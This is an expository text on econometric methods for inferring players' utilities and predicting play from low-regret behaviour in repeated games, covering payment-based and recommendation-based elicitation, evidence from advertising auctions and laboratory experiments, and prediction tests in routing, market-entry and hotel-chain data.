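Some predictions do not require an estimate. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) studies an advertiser who repeatedly chooses among $k$ options whose prices change. The method keeps every set of values consistent with the advertiser's choices and a known limit on regret, and predicts the option that is best for the largest share of these sets. When the prediction is wrong, the advertiser's actual choice rules out some of them. The paper proves that if the advertiser's total regret after $T$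 rounds is at most $f(T)$, following the predictions would lead to regret of order $k^4(f(T)+1)\log T$. With ten options, $k^4$ is 10,000, so the guarantee is loose.

Predicting the choice favoured by the largest share of possible values also requires an assumption, because the share depends on how value is measured. Suppose an advertiser's value per click lies between 2.50 and 3.33, and extra clicks cost 2.90 each. About 52 per cent of the range is above 2.90, so the observer predicts that the advertiser will buy. If the observer instead measures how many clicks are worth one unit of money, the range runs from 0.30 to 0.40, and only 45 per cent of it favours buying, so the prediction is reversed. The advertiser's response shows which prediction was better, but an observer who has settled on one value and stopped watching will not see it.

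## Changing the game to learn more

An observer who only watches has only the evidence that the players happen to produce. A working traffic light produces very little, because each driver faces either no risk of a crash or the certainty of one. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that a fixed record often contains too little information to determine what the players want, so they let the observer change the game during play.

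Suppose the light tells driver 1 to stop, and driver 2 is certain to go. Stopping gives driver 1 nothing, and going leads to a crash, which costs driver 1 $k$ in money. If the observer offers a payment for going, driver 1 should accept only if it is more than $k$. The observer can therefore measure $k$ by raising the offer until driver 1 goes.

If the cost is between 0 and 16, halving the range with each offer is quicker. A driver with a cost of 10.5 refuses 8, accepts 12, refuses 10 and accepts 11, so four offers show that the cost is between 10 and 11. Payments for stopping at a green light measure the value of getting through in the same way. The observer then knows the ratio of $c$ to $p$.

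### Players who respond slowly

This procedure works if the driver responds to each offer at once. Players who learn from experience may not, because past payoffs still affect their choices. Suppose a driver always picks the action that would have earned more in total so far, as mean-based learners nearly do. If the observer offers 12 for 100 meetings, going earns 150 more in total than stopping would have. If the offer then falls to 10, going loses 0.5 per meeting relative to stopping, but the driver keeps going for another 300 meetings. An observer who changed the offer again after 50 of those meetings would wrongly conclude that a crash costs less than 10. The observer has to keep each offer in place long enough for average play to respond.

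Negative regret makes the problem worse. A player who has done better than every fixed action by a total of 100 can make mistakes worth 100 before having any regret. Until then, the assumption of low regret doesn't restrict what the player will do.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to adjust the payments after every round. They treat the observer and the player as opponents in a zero-sum game, in which the observer divides a fixed total of payments among the player's actions and tries to keep the player's earnings low. The best way to do this is to make all the actions equally attractive, by paying more for those the player likes less. The payments then mirror the player's utilities. For a player with $m$ actions and utilities between 0 and 1, the method has these steps:

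1. Offer a payment of 1 for every action.
2. See which action the player chooses, and lower the payment for it by $\sqrt{m/T}$, where $T$ is the planned number of rounds.
3. Move to the nearest payments that lie between 0 and 2 and add up to $m$. This usually raises the payments for the other actions.
4. After $T$ rounds, average the payments offered for each action. With the sign reversed, these averages estimate the player's utilities, up to a constant.

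None of these steps requires knowing the utilities. The method works because average behaviour in a zero-sum game approaches a Nash equilibrium when both sides have low external regret, and in this game the observer's only equilibrium strategy is to make the player indifferent. For the driver whose crash cost is 10.5, with 16 as the unit of money, the average offers approach 10.75 for stopping and 21.25 for going, a difference equal to the crash cost.

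If the player's total regret never exceeds $C\sqrt{T}$, the number of rounds needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is of the order of

$$\frac{m^3 + C^2m^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds, whereas with a driver who responds at once it takes one more offer.

No payment scheme can make the estimate more precise than $\varepsilon$, the regret allowed per round. A driver with a cost of 10.5 could behave exactly like one with a cost of 10 and lose at most 0.5 per meeting, so an observer who has to allow for that much regret cannot tell the two apart. Payments still improve on passive data, since in the earlier auction with a smooth cost curve, the range of values shrank only with the square root of the regret.

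### Measuring a whole game

When there are several players, Zhang and colleagues measure one player's utilities at a time, against each combination of the others' actions. They use private signals to tell the measured player that it is their turn and to tell the others which action to play. They pay the others 2 for playing the assigned action, which is more than they could gain from any other action.

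The signals matter because Zhang and colleagues assume that each player keeps regret low for every signal separately, for instance by running a separate learning algorithm for each. A player's payoffs from helping to measure someone else then don't affect how they behave when their own turn comes. Without signals, the last player to be measured could have built up so much negative regret that their play would be uninformative for a long time.

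The number of rounds is polynomial in $M$, the number of cells in the table, and again proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the range works for players who never choose an action that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove. It takes on the order of $nM\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of players. This is close to the minimum, because each round shows only which of the $M$ cells occurred. In the routing game with seven drivers and four routes each, measuring utilities to within a sixteenth of their range would take about 459,000 rounds.

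The number is so large because the method treats every payoff as a separate unknown. If utility is a weighted sum of features, each measured difference in utility gives a linear equation in the weights, and four well-chosen comparisons would determine the routing game's four weights. Zhang and colleagues' method is safer when the feature list may be wrong, but it needs far more data than solving for the weights of a correct list.

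Because the payments are in money, the method determines the scale of the utilities. But it can't detect any part of a player's utility that depends only on what the others do, so it can't show whether two people who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma would rather both cooperate.

Payments between the players could show this. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies repeated games in which people use regret-minimising agents and can have them pay other agents for particular actions. In the original prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1. If one player keeps defecting and offers the other 1.5 to cooperate, the other does better by accepting, and the first player's utility rises to 3.5. In the altered version, a player who defects gets 1 whatever the other does, so neither would offer anything. An observer can therefore learn something from the players'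 offers that their regret doesn't reveal.

### Steering the players

Zhang and colleagues want to learn utilities mainly to steer play towards outcomes the observer prefers. After measuring the utilities, the observer computes the best correlated equilibrium with payments. This is a plan of recommendations and payments under which no player gains by disobeying, and which gives the observer the highest value after deducting the payments.

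The observer then privately recommends an action to each player. A player who obeys receives the planned payment plus a small bonus if everyone else obeys too, and a larger payment if someone else does not. Obeying is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, and the observer rarely has to make the larger payments. The gap between the observer's average result and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

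If a plan involves no payments when everyone obeys, it is an ordinary correlated equilibrium. A city could therefore get drivers to follow a regular traffic light with bonuses that shrink towards zero, and it would need to know very little about how much drivers mind a crash. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether steering in general requires learning the whole game first.

### Recommendations without payments

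A navigation app can suggest routes but may be unable to pay drivers to take them. Alanqary and colleagues study a moderator who can only recommend actions. In each round, the moderator announces the probabilities of the possible recommendations, then privately recommends an action to each player, like the mediator in a correlated equilibrium. The players can disobey.

At the junction, the moderator could announce a light that sometimes shows green to both drivers. A driver who sees green and knows that the other driver will go with probability $q$ should obey only if $q$ is at most $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is now the utility lost in a crash divided by the utility gained by getting through. If the driver goes when $q$ is 5 per cent and stops when it is 10 per cent, $k$ is between 9 and 19. The moderator can measure $k$ as precisely as they like by varying $q$, but cannot measure either weight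 in money.

For players with more actions, the result depends on how they choose. If they always choose a best response, recommendations cannot distinguish the two versions of the earlier driver who could stop, creep or go. Alanqary and colleagues describe the full set of games that best responses cannot distinguish. They plot each action's utilities as a point, and stretching the surface around the points does not change the best responses as long as its sides keep their directions. A payment would distinguish the two versions immediately. If the other driver is certain to stop, a payment of just over 1 makes the driver creep in the first version, but the second version requires more than 10.

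Recommendations reveal more if players sometimes choose a good action that isn't the best. In Alanqary and colleagues' version of quantal response, a player may choose any action at least as good as the recommended one, and chooses better ones more often. Suppose the moderator tells the driver to stop, and the other driver stops with probability 0.55. Creeping is best under both sets of payoffs. But going is better than stopping under the first set, where its average utility is 0.3, and much worse under the second, where it is −2.85. A driver who sometimes goes must therefore have the first set of payoffs.

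The moderator can use such responses to learn utilities up to scale and up to terms that depend only on the others' actions:

1. Recommend an action while the others are certain to play a known combination, and note which other actions the player ever chooses. These are at least as good as the recommended action against that combination.
2. Take two combinations, one against which a switch gains and one against which it loses. Mix them in varying proportions, halving the range each time, to find where the switch stops being worthwhile. This gives the ratio of the gain to the loss.
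3. Put all the switches on a common scale, using the fact that the gain from switching from $x$ to $z$ equals the gain from $x$ to $y$ plus the gain from $y$ to $z$.

This takes on the order of $nmM\log(1/\varepsilon)$ different recommendation schemes. The moderator must also repeat each scheme often enough to be confident that the player would never choose the actions they haven't chosen so far. Alanqary and colleagues show that $m\,e^{\beta D}\ln(1/\delta)$ repetitions are enough for a failure probability of $\delta$, where $\beta$ is the player's precision and $D$ is the largest difference in utility. For three actions and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 1,300 repetitions if $\beta D$ is 5 and about 198,000 if it is 10. More rational players take longer to study because they rarely choose their second-best action.

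The moderator may not need to learn the utilities if the aim is only to make recommendations that players follow. Alanqary and colleagues' other algorithm keeps the set of all utilities consistent with the responses so far. It picks a point near the middle of this set, computes a correlated equilibrium for it and uses that equilibrium to make recommendations. If every player follows the recommendation, the algorithm changes nothing. If a player doesn't, the action they chose must be at least as good for them as the recommended one, so the algorithm discards all the utilities for which this is false.

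The algorithm's regret is the total amount that the players stood to gain by disobeying as they did. After $T$ rounds, it is at most on the order of $nM\log T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This bound also holds for best responders, even in games where their utilities remain ambiguous. As with strong rationality, the observer does not need the weights if their only use was to find play that the players would accept.

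Both algorithms assume that players never choose an action worse than the recommended one. A single careless choice could make the moderator permanently rule out the true utilities. Players must also expect everyone else to obey, even though the moderator learns only from recommendations that somebody might disobey. For example, a driver who suspects that the other driver will stay put despite a risky green light expects less danger than the announced probability implies. The moderator would then underestimate how much the first driver minds a crash.

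### What the experiment costs

Refused offers cost nothing, so an observer can save money by raising the offer slowly. For the driver with a cost of 10.5, raising it by 1 each time takes eleven offers and costs 11. Halving the range takes four offers but costs 23, because the driver accepts two of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that with one player who responds at once, the total cost of slow raising stays below a fixed limit however precise the measurement is. This saving disappears with several players, because measuring one player may require another to do something they dislike, and the observer has to pay for this in every round. The total payment then grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds needed to learn a game with one player fewer.

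At the junction, crashes are a bigger problem than the payments, because every accepted offer leads to one. The method for slow learners would cause even more crashes, in roughly half the rounds, because its payments balance only when the player chooses all actions about equally often.

Using a smaller crash risk is safer but requires more precise measurement. Suppose getting through is worth $p = 1$ to the driver in money. With no risk of a crash, a payment of 1 is just enough to make the driver stop at a green light. With a 1 per cent risk, 0.885 is enough. The difference of 0.115 is 1 per cent of $p + k$, so $k = 10.5$. But an error of 0.01 in the difference changes the estimate of $k$ by 1.

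### Players who see the experiment coming

A driver who knows that the offer will rise until someone accepts it has a reason to wait. With a cost of 10.5, accepting 11 leaves a profit of 0.5, while holding out for 16 leaves 5.5. A driver who refuses every offer from 11 to 15 passes up a total of 12.5 if each offer is judged separately. But regret is calculated as if the later offers would have been the same had the driver accepted, and here accepting would have ended them. The driver has made no mistake, but the observer overestimates the cost of a crash by half.

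*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) analyses this problem in laboratory experiments with a single subject. In one common design, the subject chooses between a fixed amount of money and a coin flip that pays either nothing or a dollar. The experimenter raises the fixed amount until the subject prefers it, then picks one of the questions at random and pays according to the subject's answer. If the subject switches as soon as the two options are equally good, the fixed amount is worth no more to them than the coin flip. By waiting longer, they might get an amount they prefer to the coin flip.

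The experimenter may still be able to work out the subject's true preference, because subjects who value the coin flip more also wait longer. Suppose the chance that the last question counts is 1 minus the fixed amount offered, in dollars. A risk-neutral subject values the coin flip at 50 cents but does best by waiting for 75 cents. A subject whose utility is the square root of money values it at 25 cents and does best by waiting for about 59 cents. The experimenter can use this relationship to infer each subject's value for the coin flip from how long they wait, but only if the subject has understood the rules and calculated well.

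Echenique and Prasad also show that a suitable payment based only on the final decision makes it safe to halve the range, so the number of questions grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. But simply paying for the last answer doesn't work in every experiment. In their example, a subject divides a budget between two bets, and the experimenter then doubles the relative price of whichever bet the subject chose. A subject who first chooses the bet they like less can buy twice as much of the one they prefer in the next round, and so always gains by lying if only that round counts.

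Zhang and colleagues' method of adjusting payments after every round gives some protection against such tactics, because they prove that no strategy can earn the player much more than 1 per round on average, and a player with low regret already earns about that much. But this covers only what the player earns during the measurement. If the observer will use the results to steer play later, a driver could pretend to be in a great hurry to get more green lights. The guarantees for steering assume that players keep their regret low and do not rule out such pretence.

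### When the observer cannot intervene

All these methods require a game that is still being played and an observer who can change it, as a city can change its traffic lights or a platform its recommendations. A historian cannot change the game, and a competition authority is unlikely to pay shops to try out prices. Such observers depend on changes that other people make, such as a new tax or a seller's own random prices. These changes can narrow the range of compatible weights just as an experiment would, provided that the players' preferences stay the same and the observer knows what changed. But people don't make these changes in order to reveal the weights, so they may reveal nothing new. For example, if the fine for running a red light rises from 1 to 2, the observer learns nothing about drivers who would have stopped anyway.

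## Do real players keep their regret low?

Inferring preferences from low regret works only if the players do keep their regret low. Simple learning methods can achieve this given enough rounds, but people may not use such methods or play for long enough. Much of the evidence comes from advertising auctions, which have long records.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to a week of auctions on Bing. They chose nine accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and so probably used bidding software. All nine were in the same industry, and each had many listings with separate bids. For every listing, they looked for the value per click that gave the lowest relative regret, which is regret as a share of the best fixed bid's earnings.

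All nine accounts had a similar pattern. Almost 30 per cent of listings had practically zero or negative regret at the best-fitting value. Regret on the rest was spread about evenly between 0 and 40 per cent, so an observer who insisted on regret below 1 per cent would have to reject about two thirds of the listings. Bids averaged about 60 per cent of the estimated values, which fits the incentive to bid below value in these auctions.

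Nekipelov and colleagues conclude that some listings had reached a stable state while many others were still learning. But a single week of data is not enough to distinguish a learner from an advertiser who keeps making the same mistakes, or from one whose value per click changed during the week.

### Why a low estimate of regret proves little

The listings with almost no regret are weaker evidence of good bidding than they seem. The researchers did not know what a click was worth to each advertiser, so they calculated regret using the value that made it smallest. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that if each additional click costs more than the last, the best fixed bid rises continuously with the advertiser's value. Almost any constant bid is therefore the best one for some value, so an advertiser who picked a bid at random and never changed it would appear to have no regret.

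The earlier advertiser buys 0.5 clicks per auction when $P$ clicks cost $3P^2$. If a click is really worth 6 to this advertiser, it earns 2.25 per auction but could earn 3 by buying a whole click, so it misses a quarter of the possible earnings. The observer instead infers a value of 3 per click and finds no regret.

If the advertiser alternates between buying 0.25 and 0.75 clicks, the least regret is 0.1875, again at an estimated value of 3, whatever a click is really worth. With this cost curve, least regret is always three times the variance of the number of clicks bought, so it measures how much the advertiser's purchases varied but not whether the average purchase was sensible.

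Many real advertisers bid fairly steadily. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) analysed two weeks of Bing data on thousands of bidders for 13 keywords. For half the bidders, the standard deviation of hourly bids was at most 12.8 per cent of the average bid. If purchases in the example varied that much, least regret would be only 1.6 per cent of the best possible earnings, even for an advertiser who was bidding far too little.

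The experimental session with the unknown payoff $x$, described earlier, shows the same effect in real play. The row player's regret was 0.33 per round at the true payoff of 10 and 0.07 at the least-regret estimate of 13.7.

A high least regret is more informative, because the player's regret is at least that high whatever constant value the player has. The Bing listings with a least regret of 20 or 30 per cent earned at least that much less than a fixed bid would have, unless their values changed or the advertisers wanted something besides clicks and money.

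### Estate agents and recommended bids

On Zillow, an observer can also compare bidders with the advice they received. Jalaly and colleagues studied estate agents who paid each time the site displayed their advertisement. Zillow recommended the bid that would win each agent the most displays for their budget. New agents followed the recommendation less than half the time, but those who had been bidding for more than five months almost always followed it.

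Jalaly and colleagues estimated values for 72 agents in six active markets. They took each agent's value to be the one that gave the agent's own bids the least regret, then used it to compare those bids with the recommended ones. Fifteen agents did worse than the recommendation, 21 did better and 36 did equally well, in some cases because they had followed it. According to the abstract, half of those who didn't follow the recommendation had more regret, but of the 36 agents whose results differed from it, 15 (42 per cent) did. The recommendation also didn't account for weekly changes in visitor numbers, so an agent could beat it by bidding differently at weekends. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that Zillow should have set every agent's bid to the recommended one.

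Tight budgets make the regret estimates unreliable. Many different bids would have used up an agent's whole budget and differed only in how many displays they won. The regret from choosing the wrong one is the number of missed displays multiplied by the value of a display, so a lower estimated value means lower estimated regret. The comparison with the recommendation is more reliable for these agents, because if two ways of bidding cost the same, the one that wins more displays is better at any positive value.

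Jalaly and colleagues also excluded agents who stayed only briefly. Some of these may have left because they were bidding badly. If so, the remaining sample overstates how well bidders did in general.

### Players whose preferences the experimenters set

An observer can avoid circularity by measuring regret in a quantity that doesn't have to be inferred from the players' choices, such as commuters' travel time. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used data on thousands of Singaporean students' trips to school and found that the students typically behaved much the same from day to day and had low regret compared with taking other routes. But a trip that someone makes every school day is easier to learn than an auction in which competitors keep changing their bids.

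In Nisan and Noti's laboratory auctions, 120 participants bid in 24 groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. The experimenters assigned each participant a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Users clicked on the advertisement in the worst position 2 per cent of the time and the one in the best position 38 per cent of the time. Participants could change their bids at any time, and the experimenters paid them in proportion to the coins they ended up with.

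Half the groups used the generalised second-price auction, as on Bing. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges bidders for the loss they impose on other bidders, so bidding one's true value is always optimal. Participants were told their value in half the groups of each type and had to work it out from their earnings in the rest.

Because the experimenters knew the values, they could calculate regret without choosing a value to fit the bids. A participant who kept making the same bad bid would have had high regret.

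Regret fell during the session, as it should if people learn. In the second half, participants missed on average between 10 and 20 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, depending on the condition. Those with the highest value missed less than 6 per cent, while those with the lowest missed more than 50 per cent. The difference was smaller in coins because low-value bidders had less to earn.

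The low-value participants bid too much. Nisan and Noti suggest that these participants were frustrated, because a low-value bidder who plays well ends up in a poor position and gets few clicks. The experimenters assigned the values at random, so differences in education or character could not explain the pattern.

Participants may also have enjoyed winning for its own sake. If so, they cared about more than coins, and part of their measured regret was not a mistake. Assigned values solve the circularity problem only if they include everything participants want.

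Real advertisers may have such motives too. Noti and Syrgkanis predicted the bids of 68 per cent of their Bing bidders more accurately by adding a term for visibility, the share of attainable clicks that a bidder wins. They describe this as a preference for a target level of visibility, but the formula they print increases utility as visibility moves away from the target. The result suggests that the standard utility omits something, but it is unclear what.

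Jalaly and colleagues point out that the laboratory participants were paid to stay even if the game frustrated them, while an estate agent can leave. Bidders with very low values may therefore be rarer in real markets than in the laboratory.

### How accurate were the estimates?

Nisan and Noti then estimated each participant's value from the bids alone and compared this estimate with the true value. The table gives root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the true values, for the second half of the session. For comparison, the last row gives the error from always guessing 30.5 coins, the midpoint of the range that Nisan and Noti searched.

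| Method | VCG | Generalised second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Least regret | 23.37% | 25.51% |
| Average bid | 23.38% | – |
| Best response to the others' bids over time | – | 28.94% |
| Equilibrium in each auction | – | 30.60% |
| Always guessing 30.5 | 27.5% | 27.5% |

The least-regret method did at least as well as the methods that assume equilibrium, although it makes weaker assumptions. Its advantage was statistically significant only over the method that assumes an equilibrium in each auction. That method adjusts bids that don't fit an equilibrium, and without the adjustment its error was only 26.80 per cent.

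None of the methods did much better than the constant guess, and two did worse. The constant guess benefits from a well-chosen range, because the true values averaged 33. Even so, an observer who needs to know what a particular advertiser would pay for a click should not expect much accuracy from any of these methods.

All the methods were least accurate for the bidders with the most regret. In the VCG auctions, both methods had errors of around 40 per cent for the lowest-value participants and around 13 per cent for the highest-value ones. In the generalised second-price auctions, the least-regret estimate for the lowest-value participants was on average 37 per cent too high. These participants bid as though a click were worth about 29 coins instead of 21.

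Errors for low-value bidders remain large in Nisan and Noti's 2018 version, even though it uses absolute regret. Jalaly and colleagues blamed the poor results for these bidders on relative regret, and expected absolute regret to work for them too.

Relative regret does even worse. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* measures errors in coins over the whole session. In the generalised second-price auctions, least relative regret had an error of 11.06, compared with 8.02 for least absolute regret and 9.73 and 9.87 for the two equilibrium methods. Nekipelov and colleagues used relative regret for Bing, so their estimated values are probably less reliable than estimates based on absolute regret would have been. If relative regret made those values too high, the advertisers were bidding more than 60 per cent of what a click was worth to them.

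The regret-weighted average of all candidate values reduced the error to 5.09 coins, compared with 8.85 for the constant guess. The bids therefore contain useful information about values, but the least-regret point is a poor way to extract it.

The same paper tests the estimators on 108 sessions of two-player games with two actions each, hiding one payoff at a time. The error was 3.41 for estimates based on Nash equilibrium, 3.25 for least regret and 2.29 for the weighted average. Least regret beat Nash equilibrium only because the search was restricted to whole numbers, since the two methods otherwise give the same answer in these games. Least regret also beat the weighted average, with an error of 1.66 against 1.94, when the researchers used the fact that some of the games were constant-sum and pooled the evidence from both players.

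### Regret that players accept on purpose

Players may also have high regret because they are thinking ahead. Suppose two people play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and always cooperate, because each expects that if they defect once, the other will defect from then on. Each earns 3 per round and could apparently earn 5 by defecting, so each has a regret of 2.

This calculation assumes that the other player would have gone on cooperating, so a player who always defects would earn 500 over 100 rounds. If the other player retaliated, the defector would get 5 once and then 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 104, while cooperating earns 300. The players have made no mistake, but their regret is measured against a payoff they could never have earned.

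An observer who assumes low regret has to explain the cooperation in some other way. If the features include one for cooperating, its weight must be at least 2 for regret to be zero. The observer would conclude that the players like cooperating, when they only fear the consequences of defecting. Similarly, sellers who keep prices high to avoid a price war could appear to have high costs.

*A "Quantal Regret" Method* acknowledges that players may be clever enough to reach an equilibrium based on threats, in which regret can be high even though everyone does better than in any equilibrium of a single round. More experience would not necessarily reduce this kind of regret, since people may need time to learn that cooperation makes them better off.

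### Separating fear of retaliation from a taste for cooperation

Paying players to defect does not by itself show whether they cooperate because they like cooperating or because they expect to gain from it in later rounds. Suppose that after each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, and that a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player who cares only about their own payoffs should cooperate unless defecting against a cooperator pays more than 21. If an observer raised this payoff until the player defected, but ignored the future rounds, they would wrongly infer a taste for cooperation worth 18 per round.

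It is more informative to vary the chance of another round. If this chance is $\gamma$, cooperating earns an expected total of $3/(1-\gamma)$, and defecting earns $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. If the player also gets satisfaction worth $m$ from each round of cooperation, the condition becomes

$$\gamma \ge \frac{2-m}{4}.$$

A player with $m = 0.8$ would cooperate down to a 30 per cent chance of another round, and one with $m = 2$ would cooperate even if the current round were certain to be the last. The point at which players stop cooperating measures their taste for cooperation if they expect permanent retaliation. If they expect milder retaliation, cooperation requires a higher $\gamma$, and the observer would underestimate $m$.

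Other designs remove the possibility of retaliation:

- The experimenter can announce just before a round that it will be the last. Players who cooperated only out of fear will then defect. An earlier announcement could end cooperation sooner, because players who expect defection in the last round have less to lose by defecting before it.
- The experimenter can conceal each player's actions from the other until the game is over.
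- Players can meet a new, anonymous partner in every round. The groups must be large, because in a small group a defector may soon meet the same person again. In the two-action games above, each player met one of only four possible opponents in each round, which made retaliation harder but not impossible.
- The other player can commit in advance to a fixed list of actions. This should be a person and not a computer, since someone who likes cooperating with people may not care about cooperating with a machine.

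If people keep cooperating when retaliation is impossible, that is evidence that they have a taste for cooperation, but they may also be acting out of habit, because they usually deal with others who can retaliate. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with the same people until they have had time to adjust.

An observer who cannot run an experiment can look for relationships that were about to end, such as a seller's last weeks before leaving a market. If the seller cuts prices only then, fear of a price war explains the earlier high prices better than high costs do.

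## Do the methods predict play, in the same game and in a changed one?

Predictions of play are easier to test than estimates of a bidder's value per click, because an observer can check them without knowing anyone's true preferences. Waugh and colleagues tested their maximum-entropy method in three games and scored each prediction by log-loss, where lower is better.

### Seven simulated drivers

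In the routing game, seven drivers travel home at rush hour, and some roads congest more easily than others. The drivers care mainly about travel time and a little about fuel. Waugh and colleagues computed a correlated equilibrium for this game and sampled observations from it.

They compared their method with three others. A frequency estimate counts how often each combination of routes occurred and doesn't use the features. Logistic regression gives each combination a probability based on its features, but doesn't account for what a driver could have gained by taking another route. A single-agent method estimates each driver's preferences separately and doesn't account for the drivers' responses to one another.

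The regret-based method predicted best when data were scarce, and it came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. The frequency estimate overtook it after about 10,000 observations, nearly as many as there were combinations of routes. The other two methods beat the frequency estimate in small samples but never beat the regret-based method.

The short list of features helps to explain why sixteen observations can be enough, even though the theoretical bounds require far more. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove that if every outcome can have its own payoff, a prediction with no more regret than the record under all payoffs must copy the record exactly. If players want only to avoid one particular outcome, their regret is the probability of that outcome, so the prediction can't make it more likely than it was in the record. The same holds for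 every outcome, and since probabilities add up to 1, none can be less likely either. With only four features, many distributions satisfy the regret constraints, and the method can give sensible probabilities to combinations that nobody has observed.

The simulation suited the method because the drivers had almost no regret and their utility was a weighted sum of the features the method used. But the drivers also played the equilibrium with the highest total utility, and regret constraints don't capture that choice. Waugh and colleagues called their regret-based assumptions reasonable for this game in their 2011 draft. In the later version, they concede that their rationality assumption does not hold there, but the method still predicted well.

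### Four people deciding whether to enter a market

The second test used data from the Market Entry Prediction Competition, for which a laboratory at Harvard recorded 30,000 observations of students playing for money. Each game had four players and lasted 50 rounds. In every round, each player decided whether to open a business. If $E$ players entered, each received $10 - dE$ on average, and those who stayed out received 0 on average. The players did not know $d$, which stayed the same throughout a game. With $d = 4$, for example, a lone entrant earns 6 on average and each of four entrants loses 6. After each round, the players saw what the other choice would have paid, which made it easy to learn from regret.

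Waugh and colleagues used only the last 25 rounds of each game because they wanted to study settled behaviour. They first gave the methods a single feature, the true expected payoff, and the regret-based method predicted better than logistic regression and the frequency estimate at every sample size. Logistic regression in effect added up the four players' payoffs, so it could only learn whether people tend towards outcomes that are good or bad for the group. The regret-based method used the same payoffs to calculate what each player could have gained by switching. Its lead over logistic regression therefore measures how much these individual gains help prediction.

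The frequency estimate did only slightly better than treating all 16 outcomes as equally likely. Because both methods that use payoffs did much better, Waugh and colleagues conclude that Nash equilibrium does not describe the players well. This doesn't follow if $d$ varied between games. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters 78 per cent of the time with $d = 3$ and 33 per cent of the time with $d = 5$. The frequency estimate ignores payoffs, so it would miss this difference even if everyone played the equilibrium.

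A second comparison added features that summarise the game so far, such as how often players had entered and how much they had earned, with recent rounds counting more. Both methods improved, and the gap between them narrowed. Logistic regression was now better in small samples, and the regret-based method overtook it only with more data. A good summary of recent behaviour can therefore provide much of the predictive benefit of a theory of what players want. But if the game changes, an observer has no relevant play to summarise until people have played the new version.

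### Hotel chains in Texas

The third test used the decisions of six mid-scale hotel chains, such as Holiday Inn and Ramada, in 40 Texas counties. Quarterly tax records over fifteen years provided 2,205 observations. Each quarter, each chain could open a hotel in the county, close one or do nothing, so there were 729 possible joint outcomes. The features included population, income, building costs and zoning restrictions. Waugh and colleagues multiplied each county's features by a chain's share of the hotels there (0.3 for a chain with three hotels out of ten).

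In more than 80 per cent of quarters no chain acted, and in fewer than 3 per cent more than one did. A frequency estimate is therefore hard to beat. The table shows how much each method reduced log-loss on held-out data compared with that estimate.

| Method | All quarters | Quarters when a chain acted |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Single-agent | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Regret-based | 6.3% | 6.3% |

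All three methods were about equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, but the regret-based method was better at predicting which chain would. One would expect strategic considerations to matter for that second prediction, because the value of a new hotel depends on what competitors build.

The gain is small in absolute terms. The frequency estimate's loss was 1.58 bits, so a 6.3 per cent improvement is about 0.1 bits per quarter. The method therefore typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 7 per cent higher than the frequency estimate did.

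The comparison with logistic regression comes closest to isolating the effect of regret. Both methods used the same 23 features, which Waugh and colleagues had selected by how much they helped logistic regression, and the regret-based method added 156 parameters for the gains from switching. But Waugh and colleagues tested the strictest version of the method, which also requires average utilities to match, partly because it is easier to optimise. The result is therefore evidence that gains from switching help to predict behaviour, but weaker evidence about strong rationality.

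They also removed the regulatory features from logistic regression, which made it slightly but significantly worse at predicting whether any chain would act. Removing these features from the regret part of their own method did not make it worse at predicting which chain would act. They infer that regulation affects how much chains build without favouring particular chains. However, the test compares counties with different rules, so it does not show that the method could predict what would happen if a county changed its rules.

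### How predictions carry over to a changed game

The frequencies of old outcomes are little use if the game changes, since a new road creates combinations of routes that have no history. Waugh and colleagues carry over the regrets instead. They assume that players who would have had little regret in the old game, given some set of weights, would also have little regret in the new one. Write $\sigma$ for observed play in the old game and $\hat\sigma$ for predicted play in the new one, with bars marking the new game's deviations and features. The assumption, which they call transfer rationality, is that for some positive constant $\kappa$,

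$$\max_{f \in \bar\Phi}\, w \cdot \bar r_f(\hat\sigma) \;\le\; \kappa\, \max_{f \in \Phi}\, w \cdot r_f(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

The constant $\kappa$ accounts for a change in the stakes. If all journeys become twice as long, the same mistakes waste twice as much time, and $\kappa$ should be about 2. In practice the observer doesn't know $\kappa$, and the new game may have no play that satisfies all the constraints. Waugh and colleagues therefore leave $\kappa$ out of the calculation and allow violations at a penalty, as in their version of strong rationality with slack. The observer has to solve the problem again for each new game.

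Unlike strong rationality, transfer rationality assumes that players will be as good at the new game as they were at the old one. That assumption is doubtful just after the game changes, because people who learned to avoid regret over many rounds may have to learn again.

Waugh and colleagues tested the assumption on four altered versions of the routing game. They could compare their method only with logistic regression, since frequencies from the original game don't transfer to the altered ones. The table shows each method's log-loss.

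| Change | Logistic regression | Regret-based method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An extra driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| A fuel shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The regret-based method predicted play better in all four games. Its lead was largest for the new highway, which gives every driver an option they didn't have before, and smallest for the fuel shortage and the roadworks, where the drivers and their routes stay the same.

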